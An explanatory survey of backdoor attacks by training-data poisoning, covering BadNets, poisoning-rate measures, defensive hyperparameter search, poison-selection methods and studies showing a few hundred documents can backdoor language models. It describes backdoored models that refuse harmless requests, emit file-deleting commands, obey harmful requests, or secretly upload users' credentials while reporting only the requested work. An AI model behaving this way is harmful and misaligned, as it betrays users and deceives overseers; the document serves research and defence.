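# Backdoor attacks by data poisoning: strength, stealthiness and functionality

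## What a data-poisoning backdoor is and what its maker wants

In a backdoor attack by data poisoning, an attacker plants altered examples in a machine-learning model's training set to give the model a hidden behaviour. The model works as its developers intended on ordinary inputs. When an input contains a feature the attacker picked in advance, called the trigger, the model produces the output the attacker wanted. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a faint pattern of pixels or a phrase in a text. Research on these attacks took shape in 2017 with image classifiers and later spread to language models. Developers of both gather training data from sources they cannot fully check.

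### How the attack works

Supervised training starts from a dataset D of pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its label, such as "stop sign". The model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm runs the inputs through the model, uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Developers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, and check the trained model on a validation set of pairs that it did not train on.

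This training procedure does not check whether a pair has been tampered with. The attacker takes a clean input x, adds the trigger to make x^b, attaches a label y^b, and inserts the pair (x^b, y^b) into the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, describe the outcome as a model that learns two tasks. The main task maps ordinary inputs to their proper labels, X → Y, and the backdoor task maps triggered inputs to the attacker's labels, X^b → Y^b. Training optimises for both because learning either one lowers the training loss. An attacker would want a backdoor because it generalises, so the trigger also works on inputs that were never in the training set.

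Four quantities describe such an attack. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is that number divided by the size of the training set. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the last two as probabilities, with f for the model and T for the operation that adds the trigger:

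- clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]
- attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = target label]

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 photographs in ten classes, and an attacker has poisoned 250 of them so that the model will label images containing the trigger as trucks. The poison count is 250 and the poisoning rate is 0.5%. The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 per class. Without the trigger, the model labels 9,400 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The attacker then adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images that do not show trucks, and the model labels 8,550 of them as trucks, so the attack success rate is 95%.

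That last count leaves out the real trucks because a flawless, unpoisoned model that ignored the trigger would still label all 1,000 triggered trucks as trucks, and would score 10% if they were included. Even without them, a clean model's score is seldom zero because, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, it sometimes outputs the attacker's label by mistake. When the attacker wants different outputs for different inputs, researchers usually use the term "backdoor accuracy" instead.

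Rate and count can also come apart. The same 250 examples would make up 0.000025% of a training set of a billion.

### The first worked case: BadNets

Most later work builds on the attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in *BadNets* (2017). They began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary convolutional network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They had checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so none of those images could set off the backdoor. To poison the training set, they copied randomly chosen images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them false labels and put them in with the originals.

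Gu and colleagues tried two ways of relabelling triggered images. In the first, they gave triggered images of one digit the label of another, and tested all 90 possible pairs. With the one-pixel trigger, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of triggered images. In the second, they labelled every triggered digit i as i + 1, so the attacker's label depended on the digit shown. The poisoned network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for an unpoisoned network, and failed to give the attacker's label to 0.56% of triggered images. They also found filters in the poisoned network's first layer that appeared to do nothing but recognise the trigger.

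Training on more poisoned images made the backdoor more reliable but also increased the error on clean images. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, or roughly 6,000 of MNIST's 60,000 images, which is a lot by the standards of later attacks.

The second experiment used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs and a network that finds signs in a picture and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and was placed on the sign. Stop signs with a trigger were labelled "speed limit".

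| Trigger | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues judged the poisoned models' average accuracy close enough to the honest model's to pass validation. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class the attacker wanted stop signs to be mistaken for, fell by between 3.6 and 12 points, and a developer who checked each class separately might have noticed.

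In a variant with the yellow square, triggered signs of every kind were given a random wrong label. The poisoned model classified 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, while the clean model classified 82.0% of the same images correctly, so the sticker was not simply hiding the sign. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a backdoor trained on digitally edited images can respond to a physical object.

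### Neighbouring attacks

Most ways of poisoning a training set do not create a backdoor. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classifies poisoning attacks by which test inputs the model gets wrong. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the model's error on clean inputs in general. Targeted poisoning aims at particular test inputs that the attacker chooses in advance and does not alter, such as photographs of one person. A backdoor affects any input that carries the trigger, so the attacker has to tamper with the training data and later with the input. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, instead treats backdoor poisoning as a special, conditional kind of targeted poisoning.

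Adversarial examples involve no poisoning. The attacker computes a change to the input that makes an unpoisoned model err. Some of these changes work on many inputs. An adversarial patch, for example, is a pattern that causes misclassification when it appears in a picture. Unpoisoned models also have accidental weaknesses of this sort. Adding a tennis ball or a pair of antlers to an image can change the predicted label, because such features were correlated with one class in the training data.

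Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude from this that a backdoor is worth the extra work only if it offers something an inference-time attack does not. Both kinds of attacker must alter the input at test time, but the maker of a backdoor must also compromise the training data. One possible advantage is a smaller trigger, since adversarial patches cover about 2–10% of an image, whereas a backdoor can respond to a single pixel. They call backdoors whose triggers are as large as a patch "pointless". The argument is a little too strong, because many inference-time attacks also need access to the model or its training data, and only some patches carry over to a model that the attacker has never seen. A backdoor also lets the attacker choose what the trigger looks like, as Gu and colleagues noted. Still, the comparison explains why so much of the research concerns triggers that are small or hard to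 see.

### What the attacker controls

In the standard threat model for data poisoning, the attacker controls only some of the training data and can't tamper with the training code, the machines it runs on or the finished weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider datasets collected from many users through crowdsourcing or social media. Moderators remove some of what an attacker posts, and data collectors may limit how much they take from one source, so the effort an attack requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples it needs.

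One cheaper way to poison training data is to buy expired web domains. Some large datasets are stored in pieces across many domains, and when one expires, an attacker can buy it and serve altered files to every developer who still downloads from that address. The researcher Will Pearce presented this method in 2023, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA.

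This threat model excludes many attacks that are called backdoors. In BadNets, the attacker is a dishonest contractor who trains the model for the victim and can change anything, including the weights. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and batch size before training would converge, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. Their results therefore somewhat overstate what data alone can achieve. An attack called Lazarus falls entirely outside this threat model. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft's researchers made an AI agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a finished model, with no retraining.

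### One condition and three objectives

The poisoned model has to stay good at its main task, or nobody will deploy it. In Gu and colleagues' formulation, the user accepts the model only if its accuracy on a validation set, which the attacker cannot see, is at least a threshold a*. The backdoor does not have to work every time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count an attack as successful once it reaches "non-trivial" accuracy on the backdoor task, because a self-driving car or a credit model that misbehaves only occasionally can still do harm.

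Within that condition they name three things that an attacker may want.

**Strength** is the ability to plant the backdoor with little poisoned data. It is measured by the resistance point, the poisoning rate at which backdoor accuracy rises steeply.

**Stealthiness** means that a poisoned pair (x^b, y^b) is hard to tell from the clean pair (x, y). The change to the input, ε = x^b − x, must be too slight for people to perceive. The label must stay the same (y^b = y), so that the poisoned example keeps the label a person would give it, which makes the attack clean-label rather than dirty-label. An attack can meet either requirement and fail the other. For example, even if the pattern added to a picture of a stop sign is invisible, a person can still notice that the picture is labeled "speed limit".

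**Functionality** covers backdoors that do more than attach one fixed label to a fixed pattern. The outputs of the backdoor task X^b → Y^b may vary with the input. For example, a model meant to count the people in a picture may identify them instead when the trigger is present. The trigger may also be complex, such as one that changes position or is defined by what the image depicts.

BadNets is a modest attack by these measures. It used thousands of poisoned digits, and anyone inspecting the traffic-sign data could have spotted both the stickers and the false labels. Its stop-sign backdoor can produce only one output. Only the digit scheme that turns i into i + 1 has some functionality, because the network must still recognize the digit to produce the attacker's label.

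Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expect the objectives to conflict, with stealthier or more complex backdoors needing more poisoned data. If they are right, a developer who limits how much data any stranger can contribute also limits how stealthy or complex a backdoor can be.

### Known cases

No backdoor attack on a production model was publicly known when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023. People had already poisoned deployed systems, however. Cinà and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users, and extremists who fed Google's image search pictures of portable ovens on wheels tagged "Jewish baby strollers". Neither episode created a trigger that someone could add to new inputs at will.

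Since then one serious candidate has appeared, but it remains unconfirmed. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, classify the work of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator as a real-world backdoor. By their account, Pliny placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its model R1, and in 2025 users could get past the model's safety guardrails as a result. That would fit the data-only threat model exactly, because one person would have planted the backdoor using public text and no access to the company. But the original account, which Pliny co-wrote, bases its claim of poisoning on the model's behavior and includes no confirmation from DeepSeek. The reported attack was also a researcher's demonstration, with no known victim.

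Reese and colleagues reported no hidden triggers in the wild in January 2026. TrojAI's researchers had run their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. The incidents they do list are of other kinds. For example, spammers gradually shifted what Gmail's filter accepts, an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by tampering with code, and some model files contained malicious programs. People sometimes call these files backdoored models too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware in a model file runs when someone loads the file and that conventional scanners look for it, whereas a poisoned model contains no malicious code, only a behaviour that it learned in training.

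TrojAI's search found no backdoors, but that is reassuring only to the extent that the detectors work. Reese and colleagues consider detection in large language models an unsolved problem and traditional methods obsolete, so the search could well have missed a backdoor in such a model.

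## Measuring strength by the amount of poisoned data

Strength is the only one of the attacker's three objectives that can be measured in the same unit for every data-poisoning attack. Hiding a trigger and keeping a plausible label are both kinds of stealth, but they can't be measured on a common scale. Complexity has no common scale either, since a trigger that moves around the image and a backdoor with several outputs are hard to learn for different reasons. But every attacker has to poison some share of the training data, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare attacks by that share. The attack success rate alone would be of little use for this comparison, because it reaches 100% for most models if the attacker poisons enough data.

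Some poisoned examples are harder to get into the training data than others. Moderators who would delete an image of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" may overlook a slightly altered image with the right label. An attack that needs twice as many examples can therefore be easier to carry out, and the number of examples alone doesn't show this.

### Poisoning curves and the resistance point

A poisoning curve shows how backdoor accuracy grows with the poisoning rate. To draw one, a researcher fixes the backdoor, the model and the training settings, then poisons a share p of the training set and trains a model on it. The researcher measures the model's backdoor accuracy, A(p), on a validation set in which every input carries the trigger. Repeating this with other values of p gives the curve.

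A typical curve of attack success against poisoning rate is flat at first, then rises steeply and levels off. Success may be above 0% even without poison, and may never reach 100% if the backdoor is complex. The curve also depends heavily on the dataset. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports results for the same attack on three text datasets at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%. On IMDB film reviews, success was close to 100% at a rate of only 1–2%. On a hate-speech dataset, it rose from 0% to only about 60%, with little gain above a poisoning rate of 5%.

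Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define the resistance point as the poisoning rate at which the backdoor accuracy curve A(p) stops getting steeper, that is, where its second derivative changes sign. Beyond this point, each additional poisoned example raises backdoor accuracy by less. Epidemiologists use the same point to mark when an outbreak starts to slow. For simplicity, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest using the rate at which backdoor accuracy is halfway between its minimum and its maximum.

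The printed formula for this halfway value is ½ · (A(1) − A(0)), where A(1) is the backdoor accuracy with the whole training set poisoned and A(0) is the accuracy with none of it poisoned. This is half the difference between the two values, but the midpoint is half their sum, ½ · (A(1) + A(0)). The formulas agree only when A(0) is close to zero. Suppose a task has two equally common classes and an unpoisoned model gives the attacker's label to half of the triggered inputs, so A(0) is 50%. If A(1) is 100%, the midpoint is 75%, but the printed formula gives 25%, which is lower than any point on the curve.

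In their experiments, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked for the rate at which accuracy reaches half of its maximum. This method is also correct only if A(0) is near zero. Two of their five datasets have two classes, so the resistance points for those two are less certain.

### The primitive sub-task

A developer can't draw a curve for every possible backdoor, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure the resistance point of one backdoor, the primitive sub-task, which they designed to be easy to learn. They expect any realistic backdoor to need more poisoned data than this one.

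The trigger is a random pattern that covers 5% of the input. Adding it to an input x gives x* = M·x + (1 − M)·P, where P is the pattern and the mask M is 0 where the pattern goes and 1 elsewhere. The program treats an image as one row of numbers and overwrites a continuous stretch of it. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers, so the pattern replaces about 154 of them, possibly all in one colour channel. In a text, the pattern replaces a run of words.

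The developer must first check that the unpoisoned model doesn't already associate the trigger with the attacker's label. For example, an unpoisoned sentiment classifier would already associate the trigger "awesome" with the label "positive", so the backdoor would seem to need no poisoned data.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that larger triggers need even less poisoned data. They defend their choice of a trigger size of 5% by arguing that larger triggers are pointless, since an adversarial patch of the same size works without any poisoning.

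The argument does not cover someone who can post pictures online but has no patch that works on the victim's model. A trigger covering 10% of the image is useful to that person, and it should need less poison than the primitive sub-task. Patches also only cause misclassification, so they can't make a model that counts people start identifying them, although backdoors of that kind tend to need more poison. The area covered is also a poor measure of size for triggers that change every pixel slightly. So the sub-task is a sensible benchmark, but some attacks could need less poison than it does.

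Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured its resistance point on four image datasets, using the standard network ResNet-18, and on one text dataset, using the language model BERT. The last column below gives their rates as counts.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Resistance point | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Name the object (1,000 classes) | 1,281,167 | 0.004% | 51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Name the object (10 classes) | 50,000 | 0.006% | 3 |
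| CelebA-Smile | Is this person smiling? | 162,770 | 0.031% | 50 |
| FashionMNIST | Name the item of clothing | 60,000 | 0.035% | 21 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 2,490 | 0.402% | 10 |

(The running text of the paper gives 0.27% for FashionMNIST, but two of its tables give 0.035%.)

Which datasets seem easiest to poison depends heavily on whether we measure the poisoned share of the training data (the rate) or the number of poisoned examples (the count). ImageNet requires the lowest rate, but 17 times as many poisoned images as CIFAR-10. Ten poisoned examples are enough for RTE, even though it requires by far the highest rate. The rate is the natural measure for a developer deciding how much data to accept from strangers, while the attacker's effort depends on the count. The two measures can diverge much further in language models, where about 250 poisoned documents have been enough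 to plant a backdoor across a wide range of training-set sizes.

The CIFAR-10 figure is also coarse, because one image more or less changes it by a third. It comes from a model trained for only ten epochs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that longer training helps a model memorise unusual examples, including poisoned ones, so the figure could be even lower for a model trained to full accuracy.

### How much the victim's settings matter

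Attack strength depends on the victim as well as on the attack. Developers already search for good hyperparameters by training many models with different settings and keeping the most accurate. Mithridates adds resistance to poisoning as a second goal of that search:

1. Search for settings that give high accuracy on the main task (99 models in most of the experiments).
2. Measure the resistance point of the primitive sub-task with those settings, using 27 models and rates from 0.001% to 1%.
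3. Poison the training set with the sub-task at twice that rate, and search again for settings that keep main-task accuracy high and sub-task accuracy low (360 models).
4. Measure the resistance point again.

Some search tools can optimise only one objective. The developer then maximises w · (main-task accuracy) − (1 − w) · (sub-task accuracy). If the developer would accept a loss of Δ in main-task accuracy to reduce sub-task accuracy by Δ*, the weight is w = Δ* / (Δ + Δ*). For example, a developer who would give up 3 points of main-task accuracy to reduce sub-task accuracy by 100 points would set w to about 0.97.

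The search covers ordinary settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and a few regularisers that need little compute. Regularisers stop a model from fitting a handful of examples too closely. One randomly changes some training labels, and another adds noise to the weight updates. Poisoned examples are a small and unusual part of the data, so limiting what the model learns from such parts also hinders the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, affected main-task accuracy far more than any other setting did, but this was not true of sub-task accuracy. This made it possible to improve resistance without losing much accuracy on the main task.

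The resistance point rose between 2.5 times (ImageNet) and 5.3 times (CIFAR-10) across the five datasets, and main-task accuracy fell between 1.3 points (RTE) and 3.3 points (ImageNet). On CIFAR-10, the new settings also raised the resistance points of four stealthier or more complex backdoors by 2.7 to 3.7 times. In a small test on FashionMNIST, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also let the search change the network's design. The resistance point rose 6.9 times, and accuracy fell 0.9 points.

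In absolute terms the gain on CIFAR-10 is from 3 poisoned images to 16, which would hardly stop a determined attacker. Larger gains cost far more, as a series of searches on the same dataset showed:

| Main-task accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 89.3% (original settings) | 0.006% | 3 |
| 87.2% | 0.015% | 7–8 |
| 74.5% | 0.056% | 28 |
| 46.9% | 0.624% | 312 |

To force the attacker to poison about 300 images, the developer must give up nearly half of the model's accuracy. Even settings that increase resistance with little loss of overall accuracy may reduce accuracy more on some classes than on others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, and found that the more resistant settings reduced accuracy on cats, because a model that learns less from a few poisoned images also learns less from a few clean ones. They suggest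 collecting more balanced data or making fairness an additional goal of the search for settings.

### Choosing which examples to poison

In these measurements, the researchers chose at random which examples to poison. Some poisoned examples contribute much more to the backdoor than others, so an attacker can benefit from choosing them more carefully.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, were early to exploit this. They blended a faint picture into CIFAR-10 images as the trigger and counted "forgetting events", moments in training when the model stops giving the attacker's label to a poisoned image it had learned. About two-thirds of the poisoned images were never forgotten, and these mattered least. Xia and colleagues could discard 40% of the poisoned set, starting with the least-forgotten images, with almost no loss of attack success, whereas discarding images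 at random reduced success from the start.

Training once on many poisoned images and keeping the most forgettable doesn't work, because the model learns the trigger so easily that the images no longer differ in how often it forgets them. Xia and colleagues therefore use a small pool. They train a model on it, discard the half that the model forgot least often, refill the pool at random and repeat this for ten rounds. The final pool achieved the same success as random selection with 47–75% as many images. The comparison was fair because they gave random selection the same computing time and took its best result from 30 attempts, against 3 for their own method. The chosen images also worked better than random ones on networks and training settings not used to choose them.

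Later papers score individual examples in other ways. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses the model's confidence instead of forgetting events. For attackers who must leave labels unchanged, *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes methods that pick hard examples from the target class by their loss or gradient size.

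Scores of this kind can select several very similar images that teach the model the same thing. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead selects images that differ from one another. To choose 20 images to poison, the attacker uses an existing image model to sort the candidates into 20 groups of similar images, then poisons the most central image in each group. This requires a copy of the clean dataset, but no training and no knowledge of the victim's model. The attack success rate averaged 96.3% across tests with 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and between 23 and 150 on two other datasets. On average, this was 4.6 percentage points higher than the best competing selection method in each test.

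*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) exploits the scarcity of training images near the boundaries between classes. Because few images lie there, a mislabelled one can shift the boundary a long way without doing much harm elsewhere. Feng and colleagues compute a trigger that moves any image towards the boundaries, rather than searching for images already there. Using a separate model, they adjust a faint pattern across the whole image until triggered images from every class have similar representations in that model's inner layers. Because the pattern has to work for all classes at once, the triggered images should end up in the sparse region between them.

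With five poisoned images, or 0.01% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on three convolutional networks. Its success rate stayed above 88% on three transformers, even when the attacker had computed the trigger on a different kind of model. Feng and colleagues also prove, under two assumptions, that failures become exponentially rarer as the attacker adds images. They assume that each poisoned image acts independently and that the loss function has a simple bowl shape. Deep networks' losses do not have this shape, so the proof is better support for the general trend than for the specific success rates.

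Some of the paper's other claims need correcting. It puts the loss of clean accuracy below 0.5%, but its results for convolutional networks on Tiny-ImageNet show losses of 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points. It also lists 7% as the lowest poisoning rate at which the BadNets attack exceeds 90% success. Yang and colleagues' results with a BadNets trigger at 0.04% suggest that the true minimum is far lower and the advantage over older attacks is smaller than it appears.

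Even so, five images is close to the three that the primitive sub-task needed to reach only half of the maximum success. A trigger that people can hardly see may therefore need no more poison than the large pattern that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed as an easy case. Their analysis excludes triggers derived from a model's learned features, but Feng and colleagues' attack also works when the attacker has never seen the victim's model. The attack's main results don't include a test of the same trigger on unpoisoned models. A computed trigger resembles an adversarial perturbation, and if it already fooled clean models some of the time, the five images would account for less of the attack's success.

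In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) showed that the choice of poisoned examples can strongly affect whether a backdoor works in a language model. They planted three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small dataset. In two of the backdoors, the trigger was a date in the prompt, which made the model refuse harmless requests in one and output a command that deletes files in the other. In the third, a passphrase made the model agree to harmful requests. With the number of poisoned examples and everything else fixed, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used.

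Trying every combination is impossible, since there are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples from 900. Muhamed and colleagues' method, SAILS, first fine-tunes the model on each of 500 random poison sets and measures how well the attack works. It then trains a small language model to predict this result from the text of a set. The predictor ranks 500,000 new sets, and SAILS fine-tunes the model on ten of them, mostly from the top of the ranking, to test them. It adds the results to the predictor's training data and repeats the process until it reaches the limit on test runs. The attacker keeps the set that did best when tested by fine-tuning.

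The table compares methods over 1,500 test runs each, with two to five poisoned examples and 100 or 200 clean ones. The influence method estimates each example's effect separately and adds up the estimates.

| Method | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets, average | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| Random sets, best found | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Influence estimates, best found | 58% | 68% | 41% |
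| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% |

Adding up the effects of individual poisoned examples works less well because the examples interact. When Muhamed and colleagues built a set for the refusal backdoor one example at a time, the success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example had a success rate of 0%. The strongest sets covered varied topics, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding for images.

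These gaps are probably near their widest, because Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest number of examples at which the attack worked, which is on the steep part of the poisoning curve. With much more poison, random sets would presumably succeed too. But developers also look for the resistance point on the steep part, and Mithridates poisons examples at random when it measures one. An attacker who chooses examples carefully may therefore need fewer than its figures suggest.

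Choosing the poisoned examples well takes computing time and knowledge of the victim's setup. The 1,500 runs took about 76 hours on one high-end chip, which Muhamed and colleagues estimate would cost roughly $75–150. The attacker also has to simulate the victim's fine-tuning, and someone who merely posts data online may not know the model or the clean data. Sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B carried over to some other models. In tests on nine of them, the best of ten SAILS sets beat the best of ten random sets on six models for the refusal and compliance backdoors, but on only four for the command backdoor. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and kept the same poison, the attack's success rate fell to 0% under the training method used to choose the sets. Under the more usual method, which updates the model on small batches, it still reached 71% in some runs.

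## How many poisoned examples language models need

Language models learn in two main stages, and an attacker can poison the data used in either. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then trains the model further, for instance to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

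Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. This assumption makes large models look safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter (weight), or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the main experiment below.

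### Pretraining with 250 poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size received about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated the training with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

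The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues needed a behaviour they could measure during pretraining, which ruled out many behaviours that are more harmful. A model that has not yet been trained to refuse will answer a harmful request with or without a trigger. According to Anthropic's account of the study, backdoors that produce vulnerable code can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

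To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds each token of a text, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens t₁, …, t_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and measured the difference in perplexity. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably worse by that point. This measure is less precise than an attack success rate because an average does not show how many of the triggered outputs were gibberish.

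The attack worked with 250 or 500 poisoned documents at every model size and on every amount of clean text, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but it failed with 100. Souly and colleagues do not explain the failure, but it is consistent with a typical poisoning curve, which starts flat. They tested no number between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this backdoor could lie anywhere in that range.

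The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. They make up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model at its standard training length, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The second figure is about 600 times lower than the 0.1% assumed in earlier work.

Larger models also received more clean text, which might have diluted the poison, but they might have learned more from each poisoned document. These two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and twice the usual text help to separate them, because they vary the clean data fourfold without changing the model. The attack worked about equally well in these runs, but the standard training sets vary much more, by a factor of twenty between the smallest and largest models.

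### How the poison is spread through training

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate copies, called checkpoints, from which anyone can resume training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through pretraining and trained it for another 300 steps on clean and poisoned text. Each step updated the weights once, using a batch of 1,024 text sequences. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, a more specific change than producing gibberish.

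The poisoning rate in these runs ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with low rates processed more clean text before reaching a given number of poisoned sequences, but their attack success rate at that point was about the same as in runs with high rates. The amount of clean text the model had seen before the attack also made little difference. With the learning rate held constant, checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps all learned the backdoor well from four batches of entirely poisoned text.

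Four such batches hold about 4,100 poisoned sequences, many times more than 250. Some of the gap may come from the change of behaviour, but concentrating poison in a few batches is also inefficient. When Souly and colleagues compared batches that were 10%, 25% and 50% poisoned, the denser batches needed more poisoned sequences to reach the same success rate. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include some poison, so a hundred poisoned sequences in one update have less effect than a hundred spread over many. An attacker who posts documents on the web cannot control the batches, but random shuffling will spread a few hundred documents thinly anyway, so the low counts apply to this more realistic case.

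### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

The fine-tuning experiments are a stronger test of dilution, because Souly and colleagues varied the clean data a hundredfold while keeping the model the same. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 harmless ones. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, although it needed more poisoned examples. When they taught it the language-switching backdoor, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

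The researchers also searched for a formula that would fit the Llama results. With n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples, they arrived at

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Clean data therefore dilutes the poison only weakly, since a hundredfold increase requires just three or four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is unreliable far outside the range they tested.

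The learning rate mattered far more. In the language-switching runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

The Llama experiments may understate how much clean data can weaken a backdoor. For every poisoned example, the dataset included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals are the clean examples that most directly oppose the backdoor, but their number always matched the number of poisoned examples. Only the harmless examples grew to 100,000, and they teach the model little about how to treat a harmful request. A developer who added thousands of refusals might weaken the backdoor more than these experiments suggest.

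The poisoned share of the training data can also matter when there are very few poisoned examples, as it did when Muhamed and colleagues used tiny poison sets and doubled the clean data. The number of poisoned examples needed can fairly be called near-constant in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but not for every kind of clean data or training method.

### A backdoor in an agent's tool calls

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a more elaborate behaviour than gibberish or a change of language. Their model was an AI agent, which acts by issuing commands to software, known as tool calls. When the date in its instructions fell in 2026, the agent did what the user had asked but also issued a second tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. Its reply mentioned only the requested work.

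The attacker in this scenario trains and publishes the model, and so has more power than someone who only contributes data. The experiment still shows how much poisoned data such a behaviour takes, because ordinary fine-tuning on a mix of clean and poisoned conversations was enough to plant the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues made two versions of each conversation. The benign version had an earlier year, and the poisoned version had the year 2026 and the additional command. After training on 3,181 of each, the models issued the hidden command in at least 99.6% of triggered conversations.

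To separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data, the researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times. Each run used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%, which happened in 63 runs. All of these had at least 750 poisoned conversations, although in the smallest datasets 750 made up almost half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations.

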